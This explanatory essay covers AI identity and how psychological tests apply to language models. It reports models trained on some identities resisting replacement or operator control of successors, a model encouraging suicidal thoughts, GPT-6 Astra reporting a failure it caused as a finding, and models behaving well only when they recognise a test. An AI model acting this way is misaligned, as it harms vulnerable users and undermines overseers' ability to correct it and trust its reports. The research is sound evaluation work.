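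They think an AI could coherently identify with its weights, its character, a single conversation, its family of models or all its running copies together. The choice affects what it has reason to protect. For an AI that identifies with its weights, replacement by a newer model resembles death, but for one that identifies with the family, it is more like growing older.

Even an AI with human goals may need different habits from a person. A person who suspects a scam can refuse and explain why. If an AI does this, the user can delete the exchange and try a better story on an AI that doesn't remember the first one. Douglas and colleagues suggest that an AI may do better with fixed policies that reveal less. They want developers to train a character with a coherent, cooperative self-image that fits its real situation, and to give the AI room to reflect on that self-image.

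Reflection may not lead to an accurate self-image, however. Many people hold mistaken beliefs about themselves all their lives, and Douglas and colleagues grant that a simple but wrong self-image can last until it causes enough trouble. They report that current models prefer coherent identities. This fits their prediction, but we can't infer from it which identity a more reflective system would adopt.

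A coherent identity can also be a dangerous one. Hao and Ho, who trained five models on different answers to what "I" refers to, also asked them about copies and successors. The models chose these options, in percent of answers:

| What "I" refers to | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Approves an extra copy of itself | Trains its successor to follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47 | 15 | 96 |
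| This running process | 11 | 24 | 86 |
| The weights | 74 | 53 | 85 |
| The model family | 74 | 42 | 43 |
| Its goal | 95 | 43 | 46 |
| Its preferences | 84 | 45 | 41 |

The running process is the closest of these to a single human life, and models that identified with it were the least willing to give way to a copy. The other identities made models less concerned about one copy ending but more eager to make new ones. With three of those identities, models also let the operator choose their successor less than half the time. None of the five identities did well on all three questions, though these were choices in imaginary scenarios. This gives some support for leaving a model's identity open, as Anthropic's constitution does, although Hao and Ho warn that other training will then settle it without anyone planning it.

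### Human traits, unusual tools

Supporters of the continuity view can reply that these are still human traits, and that the network learned about flattery, cruelty and a fondness for owls from people. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, persona vectors usable after 0.22 percent of one model's pre-training could still steer the finished assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters and found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual Assistant. In models that had only been pre-trained, the direction representing this difference also favored helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. The characters included a hive and a swarm, but even these less human identities have sources in human writing.

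Doctors can also change a patient's mood with drugs or electrical stimulation, without giving the patient a reason to feel better. So persona vectors might differ from these treatments mainly in being more precise, because developers have access to the whole network.

The reply is right about what developers are adjusting, and knowledge of people helps them decide where to look for problems. Lu and colleagues found that models tended to drift away from the Assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A counselor might have foreseen that such conversations are risky. But the researchers reduced harmful replies, without making the models less capable, by keeping the network's activity along the Assistant direction within its normal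 range, which nobody can do to a human counselor.

The reply is less convincing for subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found that student models also pick up random directions, which correspond to no trait. Knowing about elephants, or about people who like them, wouldn't help anyone guess which random numbers to leave out, because that depends on the weights of the particular network. The same lists of numbers can give one network a new favorite animal and leave another almost unchanged. This difference meets the standard for a separate method because it changes what the learner takes from its lessons. Developers who want an assistant as decent as a good human teacher still have to check which model wrote its training data.

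## Testing machines with tests made for people and animals

Developers can't tell what their own model has learned just by knowing which model wrote its training data. They have to test it, and many of the tests they use come from psychology. These tests assume facts about people that are so familiar they go unstated, and some of those facts aren't true of machines.

### The horse that seemed to add

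In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. He was usually right even when his owner was away, so deliberate trickery seemed unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. People unknowingly tensed slightly while he tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment.

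Hans performed well at addition without being competent at it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how well a system's behavior meets a standard of success, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass an exam without being competent, and a competent student can fail one because of anxiety.

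Testers can therefore wrongly credit a machine with an ability because it passes a human test, or wrongly deny it the ability because it fails. Psychologists watch for both mistakes when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers mostly watch for the first, probably because they want to resist anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits where there is little evidence for them.

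The study of animal minds developed in a similarly one-sided way. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Buckner describes Morgan's Canon, an old rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. The rule works well for Hans, but it doesn't keep researchers from underrating an animal that has an ability and fails the test for some other reason.

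### Failing for another reason

To test whether a language model can match verbs to subjects, a researcher can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English. The researcher can also check which sentence the model gives the higher probability, as the BabyLM grammar test does. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results. Like many people, a model can follow the grammar of a sentence without being able to answer questions about grammar.

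The same thing can happen with the false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand that others can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with only pre-training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet give a higher probability to the correct ending. But Sally and Anne appear in many books and articles, so a model could give the right answer from memory. A tester could change the story so that Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. A model that still says Sally will look in the basket has probably learned the story without learning that what Sally believes depends on what she sees.

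Testers often overlook the help that people get. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences.

It can be hard to tell whether a machine does badly on a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the test also requires some other skill. Language models could solve puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ), but they did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without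 a program to help them.

That defense is reasonable, but anyone could excuse any failure the same way. A defender should name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the model then succeeds. For the scrambled alphabet, this would mean giving the model a counting tool.

A model can fail a test because it has too little time to think, an obstacle that testers can easily remove. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal calculation for more or fewer steps before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few steps it favored "jars", but with more steps it switched to "glow sticks". A tester who stopped the model early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

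### Comparing machines with ideal people

Buckner thinks critics of AI often judge it against an inflated picture of human ability. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", and it has also distorted comparisons between humans and apes. In some studies, children sat on a caregiver's lap and dealt with other humans, while chimpanzees faced strangers of another species from behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that a human's success couldn't depend on such comforts.

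Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than children do. Counting a child's ten minutes with a new toy as one example is clearly wrong. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from different angles, and the brain later replays some of the experience during sleep. Buckner would count tens of thousands of examples. That is probably too many, because successive views of one toy are nearly identical and provide less information than the same number of photos of different toys.

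Buckner also defends networks that classify meaningless patterns as objects. Such a network usually has to pick a label from a fixed list that doesn't include "none of these". People who have to choose from the same list can often guess which label the network picked. They know that the pattern only looks a little like, say, an armadillo, but the network has no label for that distinction.

Grammar tests invite the same double standard. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a network before they call it competent, while dismissing people's errors as slips. People also get some of BabyLM's grammar questions wrong.

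Even when a machine passes a test, a tester can judge it unfairly by objecting to its method, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". The two adding machines described earlier use different methods, but both can add. A machine that only looked up stored answers could not add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in its table. It is more useful to ask how far a method generalizes, which a tester can check with new sums.

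### A personality test, step by step

The Big Five Inventory, a common personality questionnaire, has 44 short statements, such as one about being talkative. The test-taker rates each from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), and the score for a trait is the average over its statements. A person's average is informative only because several other things are true of people:

| What the score relies on | For a person | For a language model |
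|---|---|---|
| The rating depends on the statement | Reversing the order of the options makes little difference | Reversing the order can change most of the ratings |
| The statements are unfamiliar | Few people have studied the test | The test and its scoring key may be in the training text |
| One stable test-taker | The same person fills in the form and goes to work the next day | A different prompt can bring out a different character |
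| Ratings and behavior are connected | Decades of studies have checked this | Researchers have to check it again |

Suppose a model always picks the last option on a personality questionnaire. It scores 5 for talkativeness when the options end with "agree strongly" and 1 when they are reversed. Researchers often average the two scores, which gives a 3. The model then appears moderately talkative, although its answers never depended on the content of the statement.

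Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found that the order of the options was a serious problem. When they reversed the options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test, about as many as if it had chosen at random from the six options. Most models were more consistent, but still changed far more answers than people would.

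The team reworded every statement in case models had memorized the test items. Most models answered the old and new versions about as consistently as 150 Americans who took both. Memorized sentences therefore don't explain most of the answers, though a model could still have learned from its training text which attitudes such tests measure.

It is harder to say who is taking the test. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual. Other researchers treat a model as a population and have it answer as many different personas, but then the results depend on which personas they pick. Psychologists normally validate a questionnaire on a large, varied sample of people, but nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be.

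### Do the answers predict behavior?

Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to people moving to a large American city who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager.

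Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores predicted behavior poorly. For sexism and racism, the correlations between score and behavior were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasized their warmth and generosity. Within a family of models, the larger ones often scored lower on racism but recommended neighborhoods less fairly.

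The study had only one task for each attitude, and so few models that a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to pass the usual test of significance. The exact figures, including the encouraging 0.47, are therefore uncertain. But the study didn't find the clear positive correlation needed to justify using a questionnaire instead of watching the model.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, took a different approach with eight open models. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, and had also filled in questionnaires, which showed which values and traits went with which replies. Song and colleagues measured how probable each model found the replies and used this to rank its values and traits. They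 then compared that ranking with the one from the model's questionnaire:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Long and short values questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Long and short personality questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Replies and long values questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Replies and short values questionnaire | 0.28 |
| Replies and long personality questionnaire | 0.26 |
| Replies and short personality questionnaire | 0.11 |

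A model that gives similar answers on two questionnaires may seem to have a stable personality that hardly affects its replies. Song and colleagues think the models recognize what a statement measures and give the answer that sounds best. When they disguised the purpose of the statements, the models became less consistent. When they told a model to answer as a person of a certain age or background, its questionnaire answers shifted much as real people's do, but the probabilities of its replies did not.

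People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with. The comparison somewhat favors people, because rating a reply as "like me" is also a kind of questionnaire. The test of the models has a weakness too, because it used ready-made replies instead of ones the models wrote themselves.

Both studies show that a language model's description of itself is a bad way to measure its traits. They don't show that models have no lasting traits, and persona vectors suggest that some do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sensibly requires researchers to show that a test measures a trait in models, and that the test conditions didn't produce the result, before they apply a psychological label to a model.

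### Ten abilities in one score

Ability tests have a practical advantage over personality tests, because a model can't raise its score by choosing the most flattering answers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses ability tests to measure how close AI is to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how test scores rise and fall together across people. Ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and working memory, each count for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent.

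GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. No healthy adult has a profile like that. People who do well on one kind of test tend to be above average on the others, which is why a single total is useful for them. An employer who learns that an applicant is good at mathematics can reasonably expect them to remember their first week at work. That expectation would have been wrong for GPT-5. Its total of 57 doesn't show this, although multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would have given zero.

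*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that decades of testing on people can't establish whether the adapted questions measure the same ability in a machine. It also isn't clear how much prompting or which tools a fair test should allow. The ten scores are still a useful list of strengths and gaps, including the missing memory that Sutton complains about, but adding them up is doubtful.

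### Grading real work

A more direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it the job, as the research group Epoch AI did with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks aren't enough. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to earlier AI systems and limit them to tasks that are easy to grade. They also can't stop developers from training models for the test, the way schools prepare students for the SAT.

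Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing score, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was studying.

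The scores also differed from what the benchmarks suggested. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.1 ranked lower on the index but did equally well on the real work. In the next round, in November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task. They also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to leave the grading to a model.

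These are small tests of one organization's work. The October round had only 11 tasks, so two or three of them could change an average substantially. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the scores. However, none of this accounts for the gap between two models on the same tasks.

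Freelance work is an even stricter test. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often human judges find an AI's project at least as good as a paid professional's. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met this standard in about 16 percent of projects. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article gives a figure of 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5, which scored 57 percent on the ten abilities. A single serious weakness can ruin an otherwise good project; a client can't use an incomplete building plan, for example.

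### Tests designed for machines

Tests for people and animals usually don't measure the most basic abilities. Konstantinos Voudouris, a psychologist who has compared AI agents with children aged 6 to 10, notes in *Is AI Becoming Sentient?* (Communications of the ACM) that psychologists take it almost for granted that children and animals see the world as separate objects. This lets them study how a child reasons about a ball that rolls behind a screen without first checking that the child sees the ball as an object. An AI agent may fail the same test because it never picked out the ball as an object, and its score won't show that this was the reason.

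Dupoux and colleagues would test learning machines the way software engineers test programs, with "unit tests" for each part and "integration tests" for the whole. Their proposed machine learns by watching and by acting, and switches between the two. One unit test would measure how well it recognizes new things after seeing only a few examples, another how quickly it adapts to a task with few rewards, and a third how well it switches between ways of learning when its surroundings change. If the machine then failed at a complicated task, the unit tests could help locate the fault.

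The integration tests would measure how quickly a machine learns something new, such as how many attempts it needs to learn a video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Having memorized a great deal helps a model less on these tests than on an exam. The tests still compare machines with people, so Buckner's counting problem still applies. Counting hours will give a different result from counting images or sentences, so testers have to choose a unit before the comparison is meaningful.

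Unlike a person, a model without saved notes doesn't remember earlier tests, so testers can run thousands of versions of the same test with different names, wording and order. This matters most for rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 conversations, 100 runs have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while 3,000 runs have a 95 percent chance. But the versions have to differ in substance, because 3,000 copies of one scenario mostly show how the model behaves in that scenario. Training on similar scenarios can also improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere.

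Testers can also look inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf consider this the most direct way to find out whether a failure was caused by something other than a lack of the ability being tested. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still failed on new problems because answers it had memorized earlier interfered. Its score improved only after training had removed the memorized answers, but researchers could find the method before then by examining the network.

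Inspecting a network can also mislead, because the network may make little use of a pattern that matches a human concept. Researchers have to change the pattern to find out how much the network uses it, as with the sarcasm feature.

### When the model recognizes the test

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and some mention it in their written reasoning. People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Drivers, for example, slow down for speed cameras. Psychologists deal with this by hiding the purpose of a study or by observing people in everyday life.

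AI developers can likewise make their tests look more like ordinary use, as Song's team did by using real requests. But models are trained on text about AI, including descriptions of earlier tests, so a newer model may recognize a test scenario that its predecessor treated as real use. A person also usually knows whether an inspector is in the room, while a model has to infer from the text it is given whether it is being tested. Clues may include an invented company name or evidence of a crime that turns up too conveniently.

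Good behavior in a test that the model recognized is therefore weak evidence, just as a child's honesty in front of a parent doesn't show whether the child has learned "don't steal" or "don't get caught". Bad behavior is also harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the scenario as fiction and played the villain. A model could also mistake a real situation for a test and act carelessly.

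If developers can find the internal activity that goes with recognizing a test, they can weaken it and run the test again, an option psychologists lack. If the model resisted temptation before and gives in afterward, its good behavior may have depended on believing that someone was watching, but weakening the activity could also have damaged something else in the network. The developers would then need to weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount and check that the model still resists.
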